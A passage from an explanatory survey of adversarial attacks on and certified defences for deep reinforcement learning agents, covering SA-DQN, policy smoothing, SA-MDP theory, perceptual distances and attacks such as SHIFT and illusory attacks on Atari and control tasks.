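The term in square brackets is the negative of the action gap at the perturbed observation, so the penalty shrinks as the value of $a^*$ increases relative to the values of the other actions throughout the ball. Once the gap reaches the small constant $c$ everywhere in the ball, widening it doesn't reduce the penalty further.

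In the earlier two-action example, the gap at the true state is 0.05 and falls by up to 0.5 per unit of l2 distance, so the smallest gap in a ball of radius 0.12 is $0.05 - 0.06 = -0.01$. Training with the penalty at $c = 0.02$ could raise this smallest gap to 0.02 in two ways. It could widen the gap at the true state to 0.08, giving $0.08 - 0.06 = 0.02$, or halve the slope to 0.25, giving $0.05 - 0.03 = 0.02$.

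Both changes can do harm. If the correct gap was 0.05, widening it to 0.08 introduces an error. A flatter network also responds less to real differences between states, some of which matter.

The penalty depends on the worst observation in the ball. PGD can search for that observation, but may miss it and underestimate the penalty. A convex relaxation instead calculates an upper bound on the penalty without searching. It works out the range of inputs that each unit in the network could receive from anywhere in the ball. Many units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged, so a graph of their output bends at zero. The relaxation replaces the bent line with a region between straight lines, which makes the largest possible output easy to bound.

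That region includes combinations that no real observation could produce. The bound may therefore be too pessimistic, but never too optimistic. If it shows that no other action can overtake $a^*$ anywhere in the ball, it certifies that action. According to the paper, computing the bound takes a few times as long as running the network normally.

The table shows average scores with and without an attack. The imitation-learning agents, which come from earlier work by Fischer and colleagues, faced a weaker four-step attack.

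| Training | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 10.1 / −21.0 | 25.4 / 0.0 | 1,126 / 9 | 22,944 / 14 |
| Imitation learning | 19.7 / 18.1 | 32.9 / 32.5 | 239 / 191 | 12,107 / 5,753 |
| SA-DQN with PGD | 21.0 / 21.0 | 33.9 / 23.7 | 1,245 / 1,006 | 34,032 / 20,402 |
| SA-DQN with relaxation | 21.0 / 21.0 | 30.0 / 30.0 | 1,235 / 1,232 | 44,638 / 44,732 |
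| Actions certified (relaxation) | 100% | 100% | 98.4% | 47.5% |

The relaxation gave the strongest agents in three of the four games, and the attack made no clear difference to their scores in any game. Without an attack, the robust agents scored about 12% less in Freeway and 6% less in BankHeist than undefended agents, which scored 34 and 1,308.

The agents trained with PGD had no certified actions, although the one playing Pong never lost a point. An action can lack a certificate even when no attack can change it. In RoadRunner, more than half of the robust agent's actions lacked a certificate, yet its score held up under attack. The bound may have been too loose, the attack too weak, or the vulnerable actions unimportant.

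These gaps in certification also make the bounds compatible with Korkmaz's finding that perturbations smaller than 1/255 could change the actions of agents trained with a version of this method. If the bounds are correct, such perturbations can change only uncertified actions.

### Is there always a best robust policy?

In an ordinary Markov decision process, some policy is at least as good as every other policy in every state. The 2020 paper uses a three-state example to prove that an SA-MDP may have no such policy. The states are like rooms in a circle, and in each room the agent can stay or move to the next. It earns a reward of 1 for leaving room 1 or for staying in room 2 or 3. The discount factor is 0.99, and the attacker can make any room look like any other.

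Without an attacker, the agent should leave room 1 and stay in either of the others. This policy is worth $1/(1-0.99) = 100$ from every room. But an attacker can make room 1 look like room 2, and rooms 2 and 3 look like room 1. The agent then takes the wrong action every time and earns nothing. The table gives the value of four policies under the strongest attacker.

| Policy | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
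|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an attacker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Flip a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

To earn anything in room 1, the agent must sometimes move in response to whatever it observes. It will then also sometimes leave rooms 2 and 3, which reduces their value below 100, so no policy is best in all three rooms. Every deterministic policy, including a DQN's, also does worse than the coin flip in at least one room.

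The example proves a conflict is possible but doesn't show that one arises in Atari games. An attacker who can disguise any state as any other is much stronger than one who can change each pixel by one grey level. The paper's standard is also demanding, because it requires one policy to be best in every state. If the agent starts in a random room, always staying is worth 66.7 on average and flipping a coin 50, so an owner could still rank the policies.

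*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) reaches a more hopeful conclusion by assuming that the attacker can only make perturbations that leave the optimal action unchanged. Under that assumption, an optimal robust policy exists, and it is the same policy that is optimal without an attacker. Li and colleagues build on their theory in a 2025 paper on optimality and robustness.

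If every observation in $B(s)$ has the same optimal action as $s$, an agent that follows the optimal policy takes that action whichever observation it sees. The attacker therefore can't reduce the agent's reward, and no other policy can earn more.

The conclusion therefore depends mostly on this assumption, and the dispute is about how often it holds. It fails in the three rooms, because rooms 1 and 2 need different actions. It seems plausible for most Atari screens when pixels change by at most one grey level, since such a change rarely hides where the ball is. But it can fail where two actions are nearly tied and a slight difference in the true state would change which is better. Many perturbed screens also never occur in the game, and the game's rules don't define an optimal action for them.

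A trained network may not be robust even when the ideal policy is. The "infinity-error" in the title refers to the largest error in any state, rather than the average. If the two sides of the Q-value equation never differ by more than $e$, the Q-values are within $e/(1-\gamma)$ of the correct ones. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $e = 0.001$, they are within 0.1, so the network ranks two actions correctly whenever their true values differ by more than 0.2.

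A small average error does not guarantee that an agent will keep its choice inside the ball. DQN training reduces the average squared error over states the agent has visited, but the network can still be badly wrong about observations it has never seen, and an attacker searches for those. This is a theoretical reason to train the network to reduce its largest error instead, although no algorithm can check every possible screen.

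### Why robust training can still lower the score

Li and colleagues found a large drawback in practice. They trained simulated robots by policy gradient, which adjusts the policy directly, and compared ordinary training with training against the strongest attacker. The table shows average returns without an attack and under the most damaging of six attacks.

| Robot | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, worst attack | Robust, no attack | Robust, worst attack |
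|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 79 | 2,101 | 1,001 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 336 | 2,095 | 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | −213 | 1,412 | 1,079 |
| Ant | 5,381 | −3,107 | 1,709 | 1,648 |

Robust training lowered the normal return by 32% to 72%. Li and colleagues argue that this happens even though a good robust policy exists. In their theory, normal and robust training have the same best policy, but either may stop at a worse one that no small change would improve. The strongest attacker creates many more of these stopping points, and agents get stuck at policies that are robust but earn little.

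To make the agent less likely to get stuck, they adjust the attacker's strength during training. They report that this consistently outperformed training against the strongest attacker. This result supports their explanation, because the best policy is supposed to be the same in both cases and only the way training reaches it changes.

How much robust training lowers the score without an attack depends heavily on the method. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, a PPO agent with a penalty similar to SA-DQN's scored 3,704 on Hopper without an attack, while an ordinary PPO agent scored 3,168. On a simulated humanoid, the return was 6,401 with the penalty and 5,271 without it. The penalty discouraged these agents from changing their actions inside the ball, but they learned from true observations, without an attacker disrupting their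 play. For DQN, the small losses in Freeway and BankHeist are more relevant than the robot results, though they come from a very small perturbation budget.

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (January 2026) also weakens the attacker during training, adjusting the strength of the attack so that the agent can still earn a set share of the reward. The experiments used an actor-critic agent, which learns a policy alongside its value estimates, so the benefit for DQN remains untested.

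### Choosing cautiously after training

An owner can also leave the Q-network as it is and change how the agent uses it. The agent knows that the true state lies within the attacker's budget of what it observes. CARRL, the method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, uses this fact. As Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, explain in their review of earlier work, the agent takes the action with the highest guaranteed Q-value across the ball around its observation $s'$:

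$$a = \arg\max_a \min_{\|s - s'\| \le r} Q(s,a)$$

Suppose an observation fits two possible true states. In the first, moving left is worth 5 and moving right is worth 4. In the second, left is worth −10 and right is worth 3. A cautious agent moves right, because the worst case is 3 for moving right and −10 for moving left. If the true state is the first, the agent gets 1 less than it would have by moving left.

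Sun and Zheng's pessimistic Q-learning builds similar caution into learning and adds a belief about the true state, inferred from the agent's past observations and actions. If the agent could not have reached the second state from its last position, it can ignore that state and move left. With a more precise belief, the agent gives up less reward by being cautious, but only if the belief still includes the true state.

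This caution relies on the Q-values being right. Kumar and colleagues point out that CARRL essentially guarantees that the network's estimates are stable, while their method bounds the reward the agent earns.

Another option is to detect adversarial observations. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen's detector relies on the loss responding differently to random noise around adversarial observations than around ordinary ones. Detecting an attack doesn't determine which action the agent should take, so the agent still needs a safe fallback. An attacker can also search for perturbations that evade the detector, but the search is too slow for a live game.

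### A certified radius from the action gap

SA-DQN's published certificates use l-infinity balls. For an l2 ball, a simple certificate follows from the action gap and a limit on how quickly the Q-values can change. A function is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if moving its input by a distance $d$ never changes its output by more than $Ld$. If this holds for the Q-value of every action, a perturbation $\delta$ can lower the preferred action's Q-value by at most $L\|\delta\|_2$ and raise another's by the same amount. The gap therefore shrinks by at most $2L\|\delta\|_2$, and the agent's choice is safe if

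$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{Q(s,a^*) - \max_{a \ne a^*} Q(s,a)}{2L}$$

In the two-action example, the gap is 0.05. The Q-value of $a_1$ has a Lipschitz constant of 0.5, and that of $a_2$ is constant. Using $L = 0.5$ for both gives a certified radius of 0.05, half the true distance of 0.1, because the formula allows for a rise in $Q(a_2)$ that can't happen. The gap also has a Lipschitz constant of 0.5, and using that constant directly gives the exact distance, $0.05/0.5 = 0.1$.

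$L$ is hard to estimate for a deep network. A safe value comes from taking the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a change in its input, and multiplying these factors together. If each of five layers can stretch a change by up to a factor of 3, then $L = 3^5 = 243$, and a gap of 0.05 gives a radius of only 0.0001. The true radius may be far larger, because a single perturbation is unlikely to be stretched by the maximum in every layer.

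CROP, a 2022 framework by Wu and colleagues, avoids this product by averaging the Q-values over random noise added to the observation. As Li, Panda and Xiang describe it, the averaging makes the Q-function Lipschitz regardless of the network's internal structure. Let the noise on each coordinate be Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and rescale the Q-values to lie between 0 and 1. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the highest and second-highest averages, and let $\Phi(x)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$.

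Moving the observation by $d$ changes $\Phi^{-1}(q_1)$ and $\Phi^{-1}(q_2)$ by at most $d/\sigma$ each. The order of the two actions therefore stays the same as long as

$$d < \frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)\right]$$

With $q_1 = 0.60$, $q_2 = 0.55$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the certified radius is 0.0064. Huang and colleagues' l2 budget of 0.168 was about 26 times as large. More noise can widen the radius, but it also obscures the image and may bring the two averages closer. The agent also has to estimate the averages by running the network on many noisy copies of each observation.

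### From certified actions to a certified return

A certificate for one action doesn't cover the rest of the game. If every action in an episode has a certificate, the attacker can't change any of them, so the agent's total reward is safe too. This was the case for SA-DQN in Pong. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* notes that the guarantee applies only to the starting conditions tested, because it wasn't possible to check every start.

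A single uncertified action can invalidate the argument, because the agent might take a different action and reach states that nobody has checked. Finding the lowest possible return would then require following every action the attacker could induce. With 100 uncertified states and two possible actions in each, that could mean $2^{100}$ games, or about $10^{30}$.

The paper also gives a general bound on the lost return, which is proportional to the largest change in the agent's action probabilities anywhere in the ball. The bound is of little use for a DQN. Its action probabilities are all 0 or 1, so the bound takes its maximum value if the attacker can change the action in even one state. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, that maximum is 19,802, although no two policies can differ in return by more than 200. Still, the bound is zero when no action can change, which motivated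 SA-DQN's penalty.

### Policy smoothing

Kumar and colleagues certify the total reward directly and allow individual actions to change. Their defence, policy smoothing, adds fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every new frame before passing it to an ordinary DQN. The agent also trains with this kind of noise, so it learns to play despite it.

Suppose the smoothed agent reaches some target score with probability $p$ when nobody attacks it. Under any attack with a total l2 budget of $B$, it still reaches that score with a probability of at least

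$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right)$$

The worst possible game shows where the formula comes from. In this game, the agent succeeds when a single noise value $n$ in the first frame is less than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, which happens with probability $p$. If an attacker adds $B$ to that coordinate, the agent succeeds only when $n < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p) - B$, which has exactly the probability in the formula.

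The harder part is proving that no other game or attacker is worse. With a classifier, the attacker shifts one picture once, so the noise keeps its Gaussian shape around a new centre. In a game, the attacker can choose later perturbations after seeing how earlier noise affected play, so the combined distribution no longer has that shape. Kumar and colleagues prove that even an adaptive attacker can't push the success probability below the value that results from spending the whole budget on one coordinate of the first frame.

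If an agent has a 0.90 chance of reaching a score and the attacker has $B = \sigma/2$, the bound is $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(0.90) - 0.5) \approx \Phi(1.28 - 0.5) = \Phi(0.78)$, or about 0.78. The table gives the guaranteed probability for other cases.

| Probability without attack | $B = 0.5\sigma$ | $B = \sigma$ | $B = 2\sigma$ | $B = 3\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
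| 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.25 |

The budget $B$ covers the whole episode. An attacker who could perturb each of 100 frames by $\sigma/2$ would have a total budget of $5\sigma$, and the guarantee would fall from 0.78 to about 0.0001.

The agent has to tolerate noise much larger than the attack it is protected from. On an 84 by 84 frame, the noise has a typical l2 norm of $84\sigma$, which is 168 times the attacker's entire budget in the worked case. The noise also has to be unpredictable. The attacker may know all earlier noise but must choose each perturbation before the agent draws the next noise values.

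For games with many possible scores, the method applies the bound to the probability of reaching each score. Suppose an agent can score only 0, 10 or 20, and it scores at least 10 with probability 0.9 and 20 with probability 0.5. Its average is $10 \times (0.9 + 0.5) = 14$. With $B = \sigma/2$, the guaranteed average is about $10 \times (0.78 + 0.31) = 10.9$.

The exact value of $p$ is unknown, so Kumar and colleagues estimated it from 10,000 episodes at 95% confidence. For a sample of that size, one inequality they use subtracts about 0.014 from the estimate. If the agent succeeded in 90% of the episodes, this correction would lower the guarantee in the worked case from 0.78 to 0.76.

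### How close are the certificates to real attacks?

Kumar and colleagues tested DQN agents on CartPole, Freeway and a version of Pong that ends after one point, usually within about 100 steps. They also tested a DDPG agent on Mountain Car. They attacked undefended DQN agents by trying to make them choose the worst action, but only when the action gap was large enough. In Pong and CartPole, the undefended agents scored less under this attack than the smoothed agents were guaranteed to score under any attack with the same budget.

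The guarantees did not scale to a full game of Pong, probably because the bound is based on a worst case in which one early perturbation decides the whole game. In Pong, an attacker has to win many separate points, which the bound does not take into account.

When Kumar and colleagues attacked the smoothed agents, the agents earned much more reward than their certificates guaranteed. An agent's worst possible reward lies somewhere between the certificate, which is a lower limit, and its reward under attack, which is an upper limit. Kumar and colleagues couldn't tell whether the certificate was loose or the attack was weak, and noted that smoothed agents are hard to attack well. They proved that their bound is the best possible if we know nothing about the game, but it could still be far below the true worst case for Pong.

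For SA-DQN in Pong, the certificate and the attack both gave a score of 21, so there was no gap between them in the tested games at that budget.

### Later certificates for total reward

In *ReCePS*, Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023) argue that splitting the reward into thresholds throws away information. The attacker's budget and the noise level limit how much an attack can change the probability distribution over episodes. Their method finds the lowest average reward that any distribution within this limit could produce.

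In effect, it takes a sample of recorded episodes and gives the bad ones as much extra weight as the limit allows. This is a convex optimisation problem with only two unknowns, so it is easy to solve. The approach also handles attacks that directly change a limited number of actions, as well as l1 budgets for observations.

Mu and colleagues report tighter l2 bounds than earlier methods. This is compatible with Kumar and colleagues' proof if the improvement comes from making better use of a limited number of sampled episodes. If the reward distribution were known exactly, neither method could improve on the threshold bound without using further facts about the game, because a single worst-case game can reach the bound at every threshold at once.

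In September 2026, Li, Panda and Xiang extended this approach to owners who dislike risk. An average treats an agent that always earns 10 the same as one that earns 0 or 20 with equal probability. They instead certify the exponential utility of the total reward $X$,

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta X}\right], \qquad \beta < 0$$

which gives more weight to bad outcomes as $\beta$ becomes more negative. With $\beta = -0.2$, the steady agent is still worth 10, but the erratic one is worth only 3.4.

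The experiments compared certified bounds for l1 and l2 budgets across agents trained with different values of $\beta$ on LunarLander, CartPole and a machine-maintenance task. Agents that learned to avoid risk generally had higher bounds, even for the ordinary average reward. On LunarLander, the bounds rose as $\beta$ decreased from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8.

The maintenance task suggests why. The agent observes how worn a machine is and decides whether to repair it, at a cost of 2, or wait and risk a breakdown that costs 5. A risk-averse agent repairs earlier, so it is more likely to make the same decision when the observed wear is slightly wrong. An agent that is too risk-averse repairs so often that the extra cost outweighs the benefit.

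Li, Panda and Xiang present the bounds only in graphs, and those for the larger budgets warrant caution. On LunarLander the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, while the budgets ran up to 1, or $20\sigma$. At that budget, Kumar and colleagues' l2 bound guarantees essentially nothing, even for a score that the agent reaches 99.99% of the time without an attack. The calculation also assumes that the attacker perturbs only the initial state. Kumar and colleagues' proof justifies this simplification for Gaussian noise and an l2 budget, and the justification extends to l1 because a perturbation's l2 norm never exceeds its l1 norm.

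## Does a small l2 distance mean a small change?

Researchers usually limit l2 distance as a stand-in for a condition that is harder to write down. The condition may be that a person wouldn't notice the perturbation, that the observation still means the same thing, or that the error is no larger than a working sensor could make. l2 distance can be a misleading measure of each of these.

### Erasing the ball in Pong

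Suppose the ball in an 84 by 84 Pong frame covers two pixels, one above the other, each 0.6 brighter than the background. The table gives the size of several changes to that frame.

| Change | l2 distance | l-infinity distance | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the ball | 0.6 × √2 = 0.85 | 0.6 | The ball's position |
| Move the ball sideways | 0.6 × √4 = 1.20 | 0.6 | The ball's position |
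| Brighten every pixel by 0.02 | 0.02 × 84 = 1.68 | 0.02 | Nothing |
| Brighten every pixel by 0.05 | 0.05 × 84 = 4.20 | 0.05 | Nothing |

Brightening the screen by five grey levels is twice as large a change in l2 distance as removing the one object the agent has to follow. The l-infinity distance more sensibly ranks removing the object as the larger change, because it measures only the largest change to any pixel.

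Whether a small l2 distance means a small change depends on the budget. The l2 budget of 1.5 that He and colleagues used for a stack of four frames is enough to erase the ball from three of them. Huang and colleagues' budget of 0.168 is only enough to dim the ball by a fifth in one frame.

Moving the ball by one pixel produces the same l2 distance as moving it by sixty. This limits how large a norm ball can sensibly be. Two real frames that differ only in the ball's position are 1.2 apart, and the picture halfway between them, with two half-bright balls, is 0.6 from each. If the two positions require different joystick moves, an agent that sees only the current frame cannot make the right move everywhere in the norm balls around both frames once the radius reaches 0.6, because both norm balls then contain the halfway picture.

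Training an agent to ignore every change inside a large norm ball could therefore teach it to ignore something it needs. Image classifiers have this problem. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, looked for changes that alter what a picture shows but not the label a classifier gives it. Classifiers trained to resist norm-bounded perturbations were more vulnerable to these changes than ordinary classifiers were. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) tested a robust classifier on altered images within its norm bound. The classifier agreed with human labellers on 60% of the images an algorithm had altered and 12% of those people had altered by hand.

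### Blur, rotation and brightness

Agents that are robust only to perturbations with a small norm might still fail when the picture changes in ordinary ways. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) tested six such changes on Double DQN agents in five Atari games. The attacker applies the same change to every frame, so it needs no access to the agent's network.

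Korkmaz used LPIPS to measure how different the changed frames look from the originals. LPIPS feeds both pictures into an image-recognition network and adds up the differences between the network's internal activations over several layers. A lower value means the two pictures look more alike, and the values tend to track human judgements of similarity.

The table gives the impact on the agent's score (0 for no effect, 1 for the worst score), followed by the LPIPS distance. Each result comes from ten runs.

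| Change | BankHeist | JamesBond | Pong | Riverraid | TimePilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner attack | 0.98 / 0.07 | 0.45 / 0.26 | 1.00 / 0.61 | 0.93 / 0.27 | 0.57 / 0.13 |
| Brightness and contrast | 0.97 / 0.03 | 0.91 / 0.01 | 1.00 / 0.22 | 0.95 / 0.21 | 0.66 / 0.10 |
| Median blur | 0.98 / 0.17 | 0.64 / 0.07 | 1.00 / 0.04 | 0.95 / 0.14 | 0.59 / 0.20 |
| Rotation by 1.4 to 5 degrees | 1.00 / 0.05 | 0.64 / 0.03 | 0.99 / 0.10 | 0.94 / 0.04 | 0.58 / 0.10 |
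| Shift by one or two pixels | 0.99 / 0.05 | 0.87 / 0.07 | 1.00 / 0.25 | 0.94 / 0.09 | 0.62 / 0.12 |
| Compression artefacts | 0.98 / 0.02 | 0.88 / 0.13 | 0.96 / 0.25 | 0.80 / 0.23 | 0.58 / 0.16 |
| Change of perspective | 1.00 / 0.04 | 0.87 / 0.01 | 1.00 / 0.01 | 0.97 / 0.04 | 0.62 / 0.04 |

A change of perspective that moved the corners of the picture by at most three pixels did at least as much damage as the Carlini–Wagner attack in every game and had a lower LPIPS distance.

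LPIPS and l2 distance can give very different results. In BankHeist, the brightness change multiplied every pixel value by 1.2 and then added 40. If pixel values ran from 0 to 255, this change has an l2 distance of at least 13 for a frame with no pixels close to white. Yet its LPIPS distance from the original was smaller than that of the Carlini–Wagner perturbation.

People might still notice these changes. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* that people can easily spot the larger ones, such as rotating the Pong screen by three degrees. LPIPS only approximates human perception, and a player who knows what Pong looks like may easily notice that the screen is tilted.

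Korkmaz also claims that agents trained to resist norm-bounded attacks are less robust to natural changes than ordinary agents, but the evidence is mixed. At the strengths in the table above, all agents did badly in BankHeist and Pong, whether they were trained ordinarily, with the Double DQN version of SA-DQN, or with RADIAL, which penalises overlap between the possible ranges of different actions' Q-values. In one case, though, the robust agent did far better than the ordinary one. Blurring in BankHeist had an impact of 0.003 on the SA-DQN agent and 0.98 on the ordinary agent.

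The main evidence against robust training comes from tests that varied the strength of each change. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to every pixel value made a robustly trained agent's performance collapse but hardly affected an ordinary agent. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and an addition of 3.1 is only about three times the l-infinity budget SA-DQN was designed for. Korkmaz suggests that robust training protects mostly against fine-grained patterns, because those are what gradient attacks add, and leaves agents vulnerable to broad changes such as brightness.

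Sun, Liu and colleagues later repeated four of the changes with their own agents.

| Change | Pong: DQN | Pong: SA-DQN | Freeway: DQN | Freeway: SA-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | −21 | 11 | 23 | 25 |
| Blur | −21 | −20 | 18 | 27 |
| Rotation by 1 degree | −20 | −18 | 26.6 | 21 |
| Shift by 1 pixel | −21 | −21 | 26 | 24 |

SA-DQN did better against brightness changes and blur, and worse in Freeway against rotation and shifting. So robust training gives little protection against changes outside the norm ball it was designed for, though it doesn't consistently make agents more fragile.

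### Realistic frames with false content

None of these changes alters the situation in the game. After a rotation, Pong's ball is still the same distance from each paddle. A defence can therefore try to reconstruct the true frame. DMBP does this using the recent history and a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noise into realistic images step by step. With DMBP, the Pong agent scored between 14.6 and 20 under the same four changes.

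Sun, Liu and colleagues turned the same kind of model into an attack called SHIFT. The attacker trains a diffusion model on ordinary play, so that it can generate a plausible next frame from the last four frames and actions. During the attack, it adjusts the frame as it forms:

1. Follow a gradient towards frames that make the agent choose an action with a low Q-value in the true state.
2. Follow another gradient towards frames that an autoencoder reproduces well. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, and one trained on ordinary frames does this badly for strange ones.

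The attack has two versions. SHIFT-O starts from the true history and changes some of the content. In Freeway, it adds a fake car, so the agent slows down. SHIFT-I continues from the false frames the agent has already seen and gradually builds up an imaginary game. It shows the agent a clear road, so the agent walks into a real car.

The table shows average rewards over ten runs when the attacker acts at every step, with SHIFT-O first and SHIFT-I second. AirSim is a driving simulator. CAR-DQN is the method based on the largest error in the Q-values, and DP-DQN combines Sun and Zheng's pessimistic Q-learning with a diffusion model that cleans the observation.

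| Agent | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | AirSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, no attack | 21.0 | 34.1 | 680 | 40.3 |
| DQN | −21.0 / −21.0 | 1.2 / 12.2 | 0 / 0 | 9.8 / 6.2 |
| SA-DQN | −21.0 / −20.8 | 19.4 / 19.4 | 3 / 0 | 5.4 / 3.7 |
| CAR-DQN | −20.8 / −21.0 | 10.2 / 15.0 | 12 / 0 | 0.9 / 0.6 |
| DP-DQN | −20.6 / −21.0 | 21.8 / 10.6 | 15 / 0 | 18.8 / 4.8 |
| DMBP | −14.0 / −20.6 | 22.0 / 19.2 | 20 / 0 | 20.8 / 6.2 |

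SA-DQN, which never lost a point in Pong under its designers' norm-bounded attack, lost nearly every point here. The defences worked better in Freeway, where several agents scored more than half of what the undefended agent normally scores. The results don't include the defended agents' scores without an attack, so we can't tell exactly how much reward each one lost.

A comparison on the DP-DQN agent in Freeway shows how the attack differs from its predecessors.

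| Attack | Score | Actions changed | Reconstruction error | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, l-infinity budget 1/255 | 30.0 | 3.5% | 3.45 | 0.0018 |
| PGD, l-infinity budget 15/255 | 29.0 | 3.2% | 4.36 | 0.1669 |
| Rotation by 1 degree | 27.2 | 26.9% | 6.41 | 0.0351 |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 22.8% | 1.02 | 0.0008 |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 51.4% | 1.05 | 0.0175 |

Rotation changed more actions than SHIFT-O did but reduced the agent's reward less. The reconstruction errors are biased in SHIFT's favor, because the attack directly reduces this error while it generates the frame. The LPIPS values are better evidence that SHIFT-O's frames look like the true ones.

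Sun, Liu and colleagues say earlier attacks are weak because norm limits leave too little room to change what a frame means. This explanation is convincing for the l-infinity budgets they tested. If a Freeway car covers 16 pixels and each differs from the road by 0.3, an attack with a budget of 15/255 (about 0.06 per pixel) can't add a car to the frame.

Painting the false car changes the frame by 0.3 × √16 = 1.2 in l2. A PGD perturbation that uses the full 15/255 on every pixel has an l2 norm of 4.9, so an l2 ball of that radius would contain the frame with the false car. A gradient attack is unlikely to find that frame, because it searches for any pattern that changes the agent's action, and nothing in its objective favors a car. For l2, part of the problem is therefore how attackers search the norm ball.

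To use SHIFT, the attacker needs the agent's policy, the true states, and a separate diffusion model for each game. Generating a frame took about 0.2 seconds, ten times as long as ten-step PGD. The researchers consider that fast enough for real time, but it is far longer than the 16 milliseconds per frame that Tekgul and colleagues calculated for Pong. SHIFT-I also did severe damage when limited to a quarter of the steps, but that limit is generous because the attacker keeps showing the agent frames from the imaginary game between attacks.

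### Is the sequence plausible?

A frame can look normal on its own and still be suspicious because of the frames before it. If Pong's ball is on the left in one frame and on the right in the next, the agent has good reason to suspect an attack, even if both frames could occur in the game. The distance between a true frame and its false version doesn't measure how well the false version fits with earlier frames.

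Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, limit the attacker by the statistics of the whole sequence. Let $\rho$ be the probability distribution over sequences of observations and actions without an attack, and $\rho_\nu$ the distribution under attacker $\nu$. An attack is $\epsilon$-illusory if it gives the agent the lowest possible return subject to

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \rho_\nu) = \mathbb{E}_{\rho}\left[\log\frac{\rho}{\rho_\nu}\right] \le \epsilon$$

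The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. The attack is then a perfect illusion, and no detector that relies on the agent's observations and actions can do better than guessing.

The paper's example lasts one step. The environment starts in state 1 with probability 1/3 and in state 2 with probability 2/3, and the agent has to choose the action that suits the state. Without an attack, its expected return is 1. An attacker who always swaps the two states reduces the return to 0, but the agent then observes state 1 two-thirds of the time, so it can detect the attack over many episodes.

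A perfect illusion always disguises state 1 as state 2, and disguises state 2 as state 1 half the time. The agent then observes state 1 with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, as it would expect to without an attack. The agent's expected return is 1/6, which is higher than it would be if the attacker didn't need to stay hidden.

In control tasks, the perfect attack starts with a false but equally likely first observation, such as the mirror image of the real one in CartPole. It then shows the agent a simulation of what would follow from the agent's actions, so the agent balances a simulated pole while the real one falls. The attack reduced the CartPole reward from 500 to 30, and an automatic detector flagged 3.1% of attacked episodes, about the same as its false alarm rate.

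Franzmeyer and colleagues also trained attackers to stay within both a KL limit and an l2 budget per step. The table compares these attackers with Zhang and colleagues' learned adversary at an l2 budget of 0.2, with each measurement divided by its largest absolute value. The percentages are the share of episodes the detector flagged. The agents were trained with PPO, so the scores don't apply directly to DQNs.

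| Task | Reward without attack | Learned adversary | $\epsilon$-illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) |
| CartPole | 500 | 9.3 (100%) | 11.0 (3.7%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) |
| Hopper | 958 | −762 (96%) | −261 (1.6%) |

The detector caught the learned adversary nearly every time and the illusory attack almost never, although both had the same l2 budget. A small study in which ten people watched videos of CartPole and Pendulum gave similar results. They called 34% of the normal videos suspicious, 32% of those with illusory attacks, and 81% of those with the learned adversary's attacks.

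The illusion depends on the agent having no other source of information. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the agent doesn't observe its true reward during the attack. An agent that could see the score, or had a second sensor outside the attacker's control, could notice that the imaginary game no longer matched the real one. According to Sun, Liu and colleagues, the method also doesn't scale to images. SHIFT-I is the closest equivalent for games with a screen.

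### Where a norm ball still works

The alternatives still use l2 distance. LPIPS is built on l2 distances between activations. Two papers measure l2 distance from something other than the true observation. Sun, Liu and colleagues call a frame realistic if its l2 distance from the nearest frame that could occur in the game is small. Franzmeyer and colleagues estimate the KL limit in practice with the squared l2 distance between each false observation and the observation that should have followed the previous false one.

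These reference points are harder to work with than the true state. Nobody can list every frame that could occur in a driving simulator, so SHIFT uses an autoencoder to estimate how far away the nearest one is. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025), which studies attackers who alter the environment's starting state rather than the observation, uses a distance chosen to reflect meaning. Someone has to design that distance for each domain, which makes results hard to compare across domains.

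It is easy to check whether a perturbation lies inside a norm ball and to search the ball for attacks. The certificates for DQNs also rely on this simplicity. Policy smoothing works for l2 because Gaussian noise is distributed the same way in every direction, and there is no comparable proof for "frames that look realistic".

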